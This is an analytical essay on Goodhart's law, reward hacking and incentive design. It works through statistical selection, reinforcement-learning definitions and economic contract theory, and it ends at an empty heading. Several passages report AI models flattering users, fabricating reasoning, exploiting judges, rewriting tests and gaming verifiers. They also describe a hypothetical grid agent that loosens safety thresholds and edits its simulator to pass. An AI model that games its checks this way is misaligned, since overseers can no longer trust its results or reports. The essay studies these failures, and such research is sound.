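Suppose the answer is some fraction *k* of her score, and choose *k* so that the remainder, *V* − *kU*, has no correlation with *U*. Because luck is independent of ability, the covariance of *V* and *U* is just Var(*V*), while the variance of *U* is Var(*V*) + Var(*e*). The covariance of the remainder with *U* is therefore Var(*V*) − *k*(Var(*V*) + Var(*e*)), which is zero when *k* = Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*e*)). With normal distributions, no correlation means independence, so the score tells us nothing about the remainder, and the remainder is zero on average. This gives

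*E*(*V* given *U* = *u*) = *u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*e*)).

If ability has a variance of 1 and a surgeon scores 3, the hospital should expect the surgeon's ability to be 1.5 when luck also has a variance of 1, but only 0.6 when luck has a variance of 4.

The best score out of many is usually very high, so the hospital should expect a large part of it to be luck. With both variances equal to 1, the averages look like this:

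| Number of surgeons | Winner's score | Winner's ability | Ability of the truly best surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Promoting the top scorer is still the best the hospital can do, and choosing from more surgeons still helps, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and her ability. In her second year, the winner from a group of 100 will score 1.77 on average, because her ability stays the same but her luck changes. Any score between about −0.7 and 4.2 would be unremarkable. Managers who expected another 3.55 will probably be disappointed in her even if she works as hard as before.

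The top scorer may be the wrong choice if luck affects some scores more than others. A surgeon who scores 5 on a handful of operations, where luck has a variance of 4, has an expected ability of 1. A colleague who scores 3 on a longer record, where luck has a variance of 1, has an expected ability of 1.5, so the hospital should promote the colleague.

### Extreme values and interventions

An *extremal* failure happens when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the relationship near the ground and then used height to look for strong wind could go wrong even with accurate instruments.

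A measure can also fail while its relationship to the goal stays the same, if people learned only a rough version of that relationship. Suppose *w* litres of water make a plant grow by *w* − 0.05*w*² centimetres. A gardener who has never used more than 2 litres will find that growth in centimetres roughly equals water in litres, since 2 litres produce 1.8 centimetres. If she then picks the plant with the most water, expecting it to have grown the most, she will be right as long as no plant got more than 10 litres, which produce 5 centimetres. A plant given 20 litres doesn't grow at all. The measure fails here even though no one is gaming it.

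A *causal* failure happens when the evaluator's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator chooses a site for windmills by its wind speed and then builds so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the regulator understood the original relationship.

Sometimes the evaluator, who wants the goal, changes the measure directly. A teacher who raises her students' marks has not taught them anything by doing so, and the marks become a less accurate measure of what they have learned. She may honestly believe that better marks will help, so the measure can go wrong even when no one involved has a different goal.

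### When someone else aims at the measure

An *adversarial* failure does require another agent, one whose goals differ from the evaluator's and who acts in a way that makes the proxy fail. In the usual example, the British in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The "supposedly" is Manheim and Garrabrant's, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the story being true. A reward for dead cobras gives people a reason to breed cobras if breeding them is easier than hunting them.

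Of the four kinds, only the adversarial kind requires an agent who pursues the measure for his own purposes, so a failed proxy is not by itself evidence of a bad motive. The hospital's disappointing surgeon looks just like one who gamed last year's figures by refusing difficult patients. The managers would have to look at which patients she turned away to tell the difference.

Even an adversarial failure reveals little about the agent's motive. The man who breeds cobras and the man who hunts them both want the reward, but they differ in intention because they choose different means of getting it. If the British had paid more when fewer cobras were left in the wild, the breeder might have become a hunter with the same motive.

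*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of current AI models into four levels. At the first level, a model pads its answers or flatters the user because such answers tended to get good ratings. At the second, it fabricates a chain of reasoning that gets the same score as a sound one. At the third, it exploits the blind spots of the judge that scores it. At the fourth, it interferes with the scoring itself, for example by rewriting the tests its code must pass.

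Rewriting a test looks much more like aiming at the measure than padding an answer does. A model can come to write long answers simply because training made whatever scored well more common, just as the hospital ended up with a lucky surgeon. Wang and colleagues describe the higher levels as strategic, which may be right, but this needs separate evidence because a high score and a poor result can occur with or without a strategy.

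### Why rare, large errors matter

In the hospital example, stricter selection kept producing better surgeons. That depended on luck following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution's *tail* describes how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. With a heavy tail, large errors stay fairly common.

Suppose half of all candidates are good, with *V* = 1, and half are bad, with *V* = 0. An evaluator sees each candidate's score, which includes an error, and keeps those who score above some threshold. The table shows the share of kept candidates who are good under three error distributions. The normal distribution has a variance of 1. In the exponential distribution, the chance of an error larger than *x* is *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, and in the power law it is 1/*x*³ for *x* of at least 1.

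| Score above | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

A good candidate needs one unit less of error than a bad one to pass. With normal errors, that unit matters more as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, it matters equally at every threshold, because an error one unit larger is always 2.7 times rarer. With power-law errors, it hardly matters at high thresholds, since an error above 9 is only 1.37 times as likely as an error above 10. Almost everyone who scores above 10 then does so by luck, which good and bad candidates are equally likely to have.

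*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results about selecting for high scores on a measure when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the measure's errors are independent of the goal. Under *weak Goodhart*, the correlation between goal and measure among the top scorers falls to around zero (exactly zero with exponential errors), and further selection becomes useless. Under *strong Goodhart*, the correlation becomes negative and further selection does harm. With power-law errors, the expected goal first rises as selection gets stricter and then falls sharply.

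"Harm" here means only that the evaluator loses what he had gained from moderate selection. The expected value of the goal falls back to its level before any selection, just as the last column of the table falls towards 50%, so he does no worse than if he had chosen at random.

An employer who hires by interview score can do much worse when the distribution of errors depends on how good the candidate is. Suppose good candidates have normal errors and bad ones have power-law errors, perhaps because a few bad candidates are brilliant at interviews. Then good candidates make up 56% of those who score above 2, 38% of those above 3, and 0.4% of those above 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a more extreme version, in which candidates can be arbitrarily bad and the worst have the heaviest-tailed errors. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the expected quality of those selected falls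 without limit as selection gets stricter.

The tail of the goal's distribution also matters. If both the goal and the error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, a huge score probably comes from a huge success. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1. These conditions may hold for a publisher looking for bestsellers, since a few books sell a thousand times as well as the rest.

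El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective an evaluator can safely be. If measure and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, the evaluator should select at least roughly the top half. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which would rule out most hiring. But the rule comes from cases with a bounded goal and heavy-tailed errors, and it doesn't apply to normal errors. In their own example with power laws on both sides, the harm began only at about the top one in four million, while the rule would have put it near the top one in 256.

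El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system shows more clearly how a good correlation can mislead. A simulated user's tastes drift towards whatever the system shows, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, produced actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best version available would have reached 56,539. They do not offer this as strong evidence about real systems, but it does show that strong selection can go badly wrong even when nobody is gaming the measure.

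Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. For normal distributions, they get the same fraction as in the hospital calculation when errors and the goal are unrelated, and a modified fraction when they are related. They call this case "benign" because the correlation between the measure and the goal fades among top scorers while the goal keeps rising. They also find a case in which errors with a lighter tail make the goal fall faster, because large errors occur with low values of the goal. So the evaluator needs to know which candidates have large errors as well as how common such errors are.

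### Defining reward hacking

The tail results concern selection from a fixed population. An AI system trained by reinforcement learning instead moves step by step from one *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to another with a higher expected reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a step could make things worse. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the proxy, and *J*₂(π) its expected total under the true reward. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

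*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

So switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, the pair of goal and reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to her. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. It may still neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms.

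This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans only the kitchen, which scores 0 and is worth 1. It could switch to cleaning only the attic, and only one day in ten, which scores 0.1 and is worth 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that in general, once the set includes all policies that mix actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

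With a finite set of policies, a safe and informative proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects that theorem to exclude a degenerate case, and extends the definition to systems that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. Such a system can have the right reward and still choose a worse policy, because its model wrongly predicts what the policy will do. For these systems, a safe and informative model may not exist even when the set of policies is finite.

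The definition is very strict. A proxy fails it if a harmful step exists anywhere, even one that training might never take. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. Under that definition, a system that improves a great deal and then loses half of its gains is not reward hacking, because it is still better than when it started.

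Neither definition refers to what the system wants. A robot that cleans the attic because it likes attics and one that cleans it to get the reward have the same *J*₁ and the same *J*₂.

### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for those preferences. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao and colleagues, measured what happens as a language model is optimised against such a proxy. Because human judgments would have been too expensive, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments.

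As *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the result, the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the model's distance from its starting behaviour, then declined beyond a certain distance. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model behaves as it did at the start. Independent normal errors could not produce this decline, because with them the goal's expected value keeps rising. The proxies' errors must therefore have been of a worse kind, at least in the range that strong optimisation reached.

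Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted distance from the starting behaviour. Increasing *K* beyond log *M* brings no benefit, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify the best of the many possible answers.

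To test the dependence on *M*, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled up to 8,192 answers and picked the one with the highest proxy score. They then recorded the highest gold reward they could get by varying the number of answers. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line.

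But a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy do not distinguish the two formulas. With the larger proxies and error-free comparisons, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues tested only methods that select or reweight answers from an unchanged model, and left policy training and human preferences for later work.

If the formula is right, more data raises the ceiling on the gain very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The ceiling also does not depend on the language model's aims. Selecting the best of 8,192 answers leaves the model unchanged, just as choosing the best of 100 surgeons does not change how any of them operates.

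### Goodhart's Curse and the man with a brother

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's Curse* for what he expects to go wrong when a powerful AI system optimises a slightly wrong version of human values. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* builds the argument on the *optimizer's curse* from decision analysis. Suppose five possible actions are each worth $10, with estimates off by about $2, and another five are each worth −$20, with estimates off by about $100. All ten estimates are right on average, but if we choose the action with the highest estimate, we will choose a bad one about nine times in ten.

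Let *V* be what people value and *U* the utility function that the AI system has ended up with. A system that searches for the highest *U* will tend to find places where *U* is higher than *V*. It does this without looking for loopholes, and it need not bear anyone ill will. A more powerful system searches more possibilities, so it finds more of the places where *U* is wrong.

Designers can have the system treat *U* as an uncertain estimate, so that it learns from people and avoids risky actions. Arbital argues that they must still define what the system is estimating, and that they could get this wrong too. In its example, they define human values in terms of what human brains want. While the system knows little about brains, its uncertainty protects people from this mistake, because it listens when they object. Later it scans a brain, concludes that what brains want most is heroin, and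 no longer learns anything from people shouting "stop".

One critic objected that this argument proves too much. His brother cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way, and he thinks he would still have a good life if his brother became superintelligent and ran the world. If imperfect values always lead to ruin under strong optimisation, then either the brother's concern is perfect or the critic is badly mistaken about him. A defender of the curse can answer that people consider only a few plans, so their mistakes never do much damage. The critic replied that he would never help his brother by rating an enormous number of plans and carrying out the winner, because he already knows this is a foolish way to decide.

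Examples from family life can't settle the disagreement, because hardly anyone searches very hard for ways to make a brother happy. Suppose Tom wants his brother Sam to be happy, while Sam's paid guardian wants only the bonus he gets each time Sam smiles. If they can choose between a film, a walk and a dull lecture, both will probably avoid the lecture, so the difference between Tom's good motive and the guardian's bad one won't be visible.

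Suppose both then receive a list of ten thousand plans, including a drug that would keep Sam smiling in a stupor. The guardian picks the drug, but Tom is horrified when he reads about it. Both searched the same list, so the strength of the search cannot explain why Sam is better off with Tom. The objection is therefore partly right, because the motive does limit the damage.

But suppose Tom has a program that scores a billion plans by his own idea of a good life for Sam, and he carries out the winner without reading it. Although his love for Sam went into the scoring, the winner is still likely to be a plan that his idea overrates. He would do much better to read it first and ask Sam about it. If Sam's opinion is as accurate as Tom's score and its errors are independent, averaging the two raises the fraction in the hospital formula from 1/2 to 2/3 (with the variance of *V* and of each error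 equal to 1). Unlike the guardian, Tom has a reason to ask, because he cares whether Sam is happy and not just whether the plan scores high.

Asking Sam is also a measurement, so if Tom keeps looking until he finds a plan that scores well, reads well and pleases Sam, he may find one that both of them will regret. Tom's motive protects Sam only from mistakes that one of them would recognise on seeing the plan, and a stronger search finds more mistakes that neither would notice. The critic has shown that wanting the right thing imperfectly need not be ruinous, but the fact that things turn out well for most brothers is weak evidence about what would happen after a search of a billion plans.

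Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly worked out exactly when the curse occurs. It mentions Garrabrant's observation that when *U* and *V* are normally distributed and positively correlated, choosing the highest *U* is the best way to get a high *V*. The critic and Yudkowsky may therefore disagree mostly about the tails of the distribution. An ordinary brother's idea of a good life is wrong in many small ways, but under strong search the important question is whether it is also hugely wrong about a few strange plans.

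### Whether the gap can be closed

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that what a trained system does will always differ from what its developers want. Even if the objective were perfect, the system would fall short of it for three reasons. A model of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly, a finite set of examples does not fully determine that behaviour, and training stops before finding the best version available. The objective is also imperfect, because human preferences are vague, dependent on context and often inconsistent, even within one person.

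The gap between a proxy and the goal will almost certainly never be exactly zero, but it can be too small to matter. If the hospital reduced the variance of luck to 0.01, a surgeon who scored 3 would have an expected ability of 2.97. A proxy can also have the wrong value for every option and still rank them all correctly. We need to know how the gap behaves under strong selection.

On that point, *Take Goodhart Seriously* relies on the tail results, which it acknowledges cover only particular families of distributions. It calls strong Goodhart a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems, arguing that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective leaves out. A result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), as reported by Skalse and colleagues, gives this some support. It shows that optimising a proxy that omits some relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily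 low, but it also assumes diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

Having many dimensions could also help, because a sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, and normal errors are the harmless kind. But the errors do not average out if a search pushes one neglected dimension very far while the others stay the same. Which of these happens will vary with the system and the task, so "default" seems too strong a word for what the mathematics shows.

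The paper also argues that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance, because they cannot write the true goal down as a formula. But people can often judge particular results without a formula. A hospital can send experienced surgeons to watch the top scorers operate, and compare the top 10% with the top 1%. If the top 1% are no better, the hospital has selected too hard. The experienced surgeons may make mistakes, and they can only judge levels of selection the hospital has already tried.

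Gradual testing is a reasonable alternative to a fixed limit on optimisation when failures are visible and easy to reverse. A fixed limit can also rule out better choices. If the errors turn out to be normally distributed, a hospital that never chooses from more than 100 surgeons gives up nearly a full unit of ability compared with choosing from 10,000. The case for a limit is strongest where the first failure could be irreversible, but developers would then have to accept this loss without ever learning whether the limit had been necessary.

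## Rewarding results or rewarding conduct

A hospital that pays surgeons a bonus for high survival rates gives them a reason to change what they do. Some of these changes, such as turning away frail patients, will raise the rate without improving anyone's surgery. The hospital could instead pay surgeons for washing their hands and following an agreed procedure. The first scheme is an example of *outcome-based evaluation*, which scores an agent by the results of its actions, however it produced them. The second is an example of *conduct-based evaluation*, which scores the actions or reasoning steps themselves, whatever results follow.

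*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 management article, observes that most organisms find out what brings rewards and then do it, or pretend to, and often do little else. One of Kerr's examples is that American soldiers could go home from the Second World War when their side won, but from Vietnam when their tour of duty ended. The government hoped for victory in both wars, but only the first arrangement rewarded it. The wars differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from this example how much the rule changed the way soldiers fought.

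In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) says Kerr's article could have served as a warning to the bank Wells Fargo, where large bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. But he thinks the article offers few alternatives. Economists have since worked out in some detail what an employer should pay for when she can't see what her employee is doing.

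### Paying for evidence of effort

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström considers an agent whose effort is hidden and whose results also depend on luck. Paying by results encourages effort but makes the agent's income risky, which he dislikes. The employer may also have other information, such as a supervisor's impression. Holmström proves that this information can make both better off if and only if it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result alone does not.

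Suppose a repairman services the bearings of a machine but cannot touch its sealed control board. The bearings fail within a year 10% of the time if he is careful and 40% of the time if he is careless. The board fails 20% of the time whatever he does. (These numbers are invented, but Holmström uses a similar case.)

| What happens | If careful | If careless | Careless ÷ careful |
|---|---|---|---|
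| Nothing fails | 72% | 48% | 0.67 |
| Only the board fails | 18% | 12% | 0.67 |
| The bearings fail | 10% | 40% | 4 |

An owner who knows only that the machine broke down has weak evidence that the repairman was careless, since a breakdown is 1.9 times as likely with a careless repairman as with a careful one. If she opens the machine and finds that only the board has failed, she has the same evidence about him as if nothing had failed.

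In the lecture's version of the model, the best pay *s* for a result *x* satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ(1 − *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)/*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)),

where *f*<sub>L</sub> and *f*<sub>H</sub> are the probabilities of the result under low and high effort, λ and μ are positive constants, and *u*′ is the value to the agent of a little more money. Since *u*′ falls as he gets richer, his pay should rise as the ratio in the last column of the table falls. The repairman should earn the same when only the board fails as when nothing does.

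Holmström points out that, oddly, the owner docks the repairman's pay for a broken bearing even though she doesn't blame him for it. She has designed the pay so that his best choice is to be careful, so she already knows that he was careful and has nothing to infer from the breakage. She docks his pay because otherwise he would have had no reason to take care.

However, the same reasoning does not support harsher penalties for worse accidents. If someone's precautions affect only whether an accident happens, and not how bad it is, the amount of damage gives no further information about them. Holmström shows that a risk-neutral insurer should then charge him a fixed sum for having the accident and pay the rest, however large the loss. By this argument, a driver whose care affects only whether she hits anyone should face the same penalty for a broken arm as for a death.

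The theorem also assumes that information is free. When it isn't, Holmström suggests investigating only after bad results, or investigating at random. Random checks have an advantage when bad conduct can end well by luck. If a drunk driver always gets home safely, police will never investigate him for an accident, but they may stop him for a random breath test. If driving home is worth $50 to him and he doesn't mind risk, a 1% chance of a fine above $5,000 is enough to deter him.

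The original proof relied on a mathematical shortcut that covers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces it with a condition that also covers large ones, such as not turning up. The basic recommendation still favours looking at conduct as well as results whenever conduct is easy to observe. The discussion so far, however, covers only agents with a single task.

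### When good pay for one task spoils another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an agent with several tasks. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover.

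Suppose a teacher spends *t*₁ hours a week on basic skills, which a test measures, and *t*₂ hours on essays, which nobody measures. The effort costs her

½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 6*t*₁ − 6*t*₂.

The last two terms are there because she enjoys some teaching, and the middle term because time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. An hour on basic skills is worth 3 to the school and an hour on essays is worth 8. If the school pays a bonus for each hour's worth of progress on the test, she will choose these hours:

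| Bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on essays | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 |

The largest bonus doubles the measured progress but makes the school worse off, even before the school pays it. The bonus does harm because the teacher spends less time on something valuable that the test leaves out. The test is perfectly accurate here, and the teacher doesn't cheat, though some teachers do. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography class.

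Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus when the agent does some of both tasks. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. Let *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and *C*₁₂ how much each makes the other more tiring. If *r* is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the test, the best bonus is

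(*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

For our teacher, the best bonus is (3 − *B*₂/2) / (1 + ¾*r*σ²). If an hour on essays were worth 4, the best bonus would be 1 with a perfectly accurate test, and 0.25 with a test noisy enough to make *r*σ² equal to 4. At 6, the best bonus would be zero however accurate the test was. At 8, the formula gives −1 with that perfect test, so the school should in theory fine her for her pupils' progress. But she could avoid the fine by telling them to give wrong answers, so the school would do better to pay a flat wage.

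The result reverses when the two tasks help each other, meaning *C*₁₂ is negative. For example, if pupils who can spell are easier to teach to write, a bonus for basic skills also increases the time spent on essays. So critics of test-based pay need to show that the tasks compete for the teacher's time, not only that the test is narrow.

Holmstrom and Milgrom go further with the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and an hour of either kind of work is equally tiring, any bonus for finishing on time makes him neglect the details entirely. A fixed wage is then best, even if he doesn't mind risk.

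This assumes that the builder will work up to some number of hours without a bonus, and that within those hours he doesn't mind which task he does, so he does what the owner asks. Most earlier models treated all work as unpleasant. The fixed wage works because the builder is already willing to do a fair amount of good work, and it would be a poor choice for one who wasn't. An employer who can't measure what matters therefore has a practical reason to care about motives when hiring.

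She can also redesign the job. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught essay writing, the school could pay the first by results without reducing the time spent on essays. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend grouping easily measured tasks together for this reason.

Some evidence fits their theory. Studies of the electronics industry found that companies tended to use their own employees to sell, rather than independent agents on commission, when it was hard to measure what each person sold. Fast-food companies typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentives, while the owner of a nearly identical franchise kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. These patterns could have other causes, since people who buy a franchise may differ from people who apply to manage a company-owned restaurant. But if stronger incentives were always better, it would be hard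 to explain why such similar restaurants reward the people who run them so differently.

### A theorem about objectives that score only outcomes

Like a school, the designer of an AI system can leave something out of what they reward, and a very capable system may find far stranger ways to do well on the rest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The designer rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so its code still passes.

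Marklund and colleagues call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes and *deontological* if it scores actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. This second label doesn't match Kant's idea of duty, which would not have included imitation. Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause catastrophe, because making the objective safe would take more information than a designer could supply.

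Their theorem puts a lower limit on that information. Let *r* be the true reward, *q* the proxy that the agent maximises, and *I*(*r*; *q*) the number of bits of information that *q* carries about *r*. Let *T* be the safety threshold, meaning the lowest average true reward that does not count as catastrophic. The baseline *b* is the average true reward that a capable agent would achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to what people want, plus half a standard deviation. Finally, take the outcome that a capable agent has the best chance of bringing about, averaged over the environments it might face, and call that chance *p*. If the agent's average true reward reaches *T*, then

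*I*(*r*; *q*) ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*T*, *b*),

where *D*(*T*, *b*) = *T* log₂(*T*/*b*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *b*)).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities *T* and *b*. It is large when an agent with arbitrary goals would rarely bring about a safe outcome. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that whether the agent can reach an outcome does not depend on how good it is.

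A toy case shows where the 1/*p* comes from. There are infinitely many outcomes, and each is safe with probability *b* and reachable with probability *p*, independently of everything else. The designer has to rank the outcomes before anyone knows which are reachable. The agent then finds out and chooses the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. We can imagine that each outcome has a random label from 1 to 1/*p*, and that one label is drawn at random and only the outcomes with that label are reachable. The designer doesn't know which label will be drawn, so the highest-ranked outcome under every label has to have a good chance of being safe. This takes at least *D* bits on average for each of the 1/*p* labels.

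Random behaviour is much safer in this case. Marklund and colleagues assume that a randomly chosen policy is more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. The danger comes from an agent that is good at achieving the outcomes its objective ranks highest.

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and a *p* of one in a million, *D* is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.33 bits. The bound is then 2.3 million bits, which is under 0.3 megabytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text. A threshold of 0.5 means just an even chance of safety in the toy case, but raising it to 0.99 increases the bound to only 0.8 megabytes.

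In the toy case, the designer can meet the 0.5 threshold with a message not much longer than the lower bound, which by itself only rules out shorter messages. She could divide the outcomes into blocks of 512 and name one safe outcome in each, using 9 bits per block. (About 99.4% of blocks contain one.) The agent goes down the list until it finds an outcome it can reach. With 700,000 blocks, the list takes up less than 0.8 megabytes and gives the agent a slightly better than even chance of ending up somewhere safe.

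Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. They reason that describing a single outcome, including all the future logs and prompts, could take terabytes, and that the designer would have to list millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is probably unreachable. But *D* reflects the information needed to *pick out* a safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe one. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking one out takes about 7 bits, however long its description is. It would take a terabyte only if one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

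Such a tiny fraction is not absurd, because nearly all possible log files of that length are gibberish. But a short rule can exclude gibberish, and a designer who can use it doesn't have to list the sensible files one by one. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules, because it assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Under that assumption, two days of grid operation whose logs differ by a single character would have unrelated values.

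Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which they sort outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes may be reachable in the same environments. If the agent can reach either all of a group or none of it, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

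That seems wrong for their own example. A particular log is so unlikely partly because it depends on details such as which prompts users happen to type, and those details differ between equally good outcomes. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reached, the chance of reaching at least one of them is about one in 1,000, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits. With a million outcomes in the group, it falls below 4 bits. A defender of the theorem could fairly reply that the designer must also tell the agent which outcomes belong together, and that a capable agent will look for places where she grouped them wrongly. This is a real worry, but the theorem does not measure it.

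Another result in the paper needs less extreme assumptions. Suppose the agent is penalised for moving away from a policy that uses no information about the world or about what people want. Then even a proxy with very little information can do better than the uninformed policies, provided that some of the best of those policies are really better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". It fits the experiments in which language models improved before they got worse under stronger optimisation. But it shows only that some proxy and some limit on the agent will work, and a designer still has to find them.

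Much of the information the theorem requires is needed only because the designer must rank the outcomes in advance. If *p* were 1, the bound in our example would be 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. A designer who could wait until the agent had discovered its options, and then judge only those, would need to supply much less information. Marklund and colleagues similarly recommend updating the objective while the agent is working.

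### Right answers reached the wrong way

Even an evaluator who scores the outcome correctly may learn less than she thinks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies language models on puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A program checks whether the model's rule labels each train in the puzzle correctly. Some models passed this check by listing which trains went east instead of finding a rule.

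The paper's remedy is to test the same output on a second puzzle with the same logical structure. If the second puzzle renames the trains, for example, a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names fails. The shortcut appeared in models trained with *verifiable rewards* (scores from an automatic check of the answer), such as GPT-5, but not in models without this training, such as GPT-4o. It became more common on harder puzzles and when the models used more computation on an answer.

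Those models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so the comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause. But the researchers also trained models themselves. Rewarding them for passing the original check produced the shortcut, and rewarding them for passing the stricter one eliminated it. The stricter check still depends only on the model's output, but like the case of the traveller who will never return to the shop, it makes the good and bad methods give different results.

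Mathematics is a harder case because the final answer to a problem is often just a number. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Yuan and colleagues found many solutions that reached the correct answer through reasoning that did not support it. They call a jump to the right answer without a valid derivation a "miracle step". Their experiments linked these jumps to memorisation, which suggests that the model had sometimes recalled the answer from its training data.

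Counting correct answers can be especially misleading when a model has many attempts. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A researcher who counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts is correct should read the working before concluding that the model can do the mathematics.

### Scoring the steps

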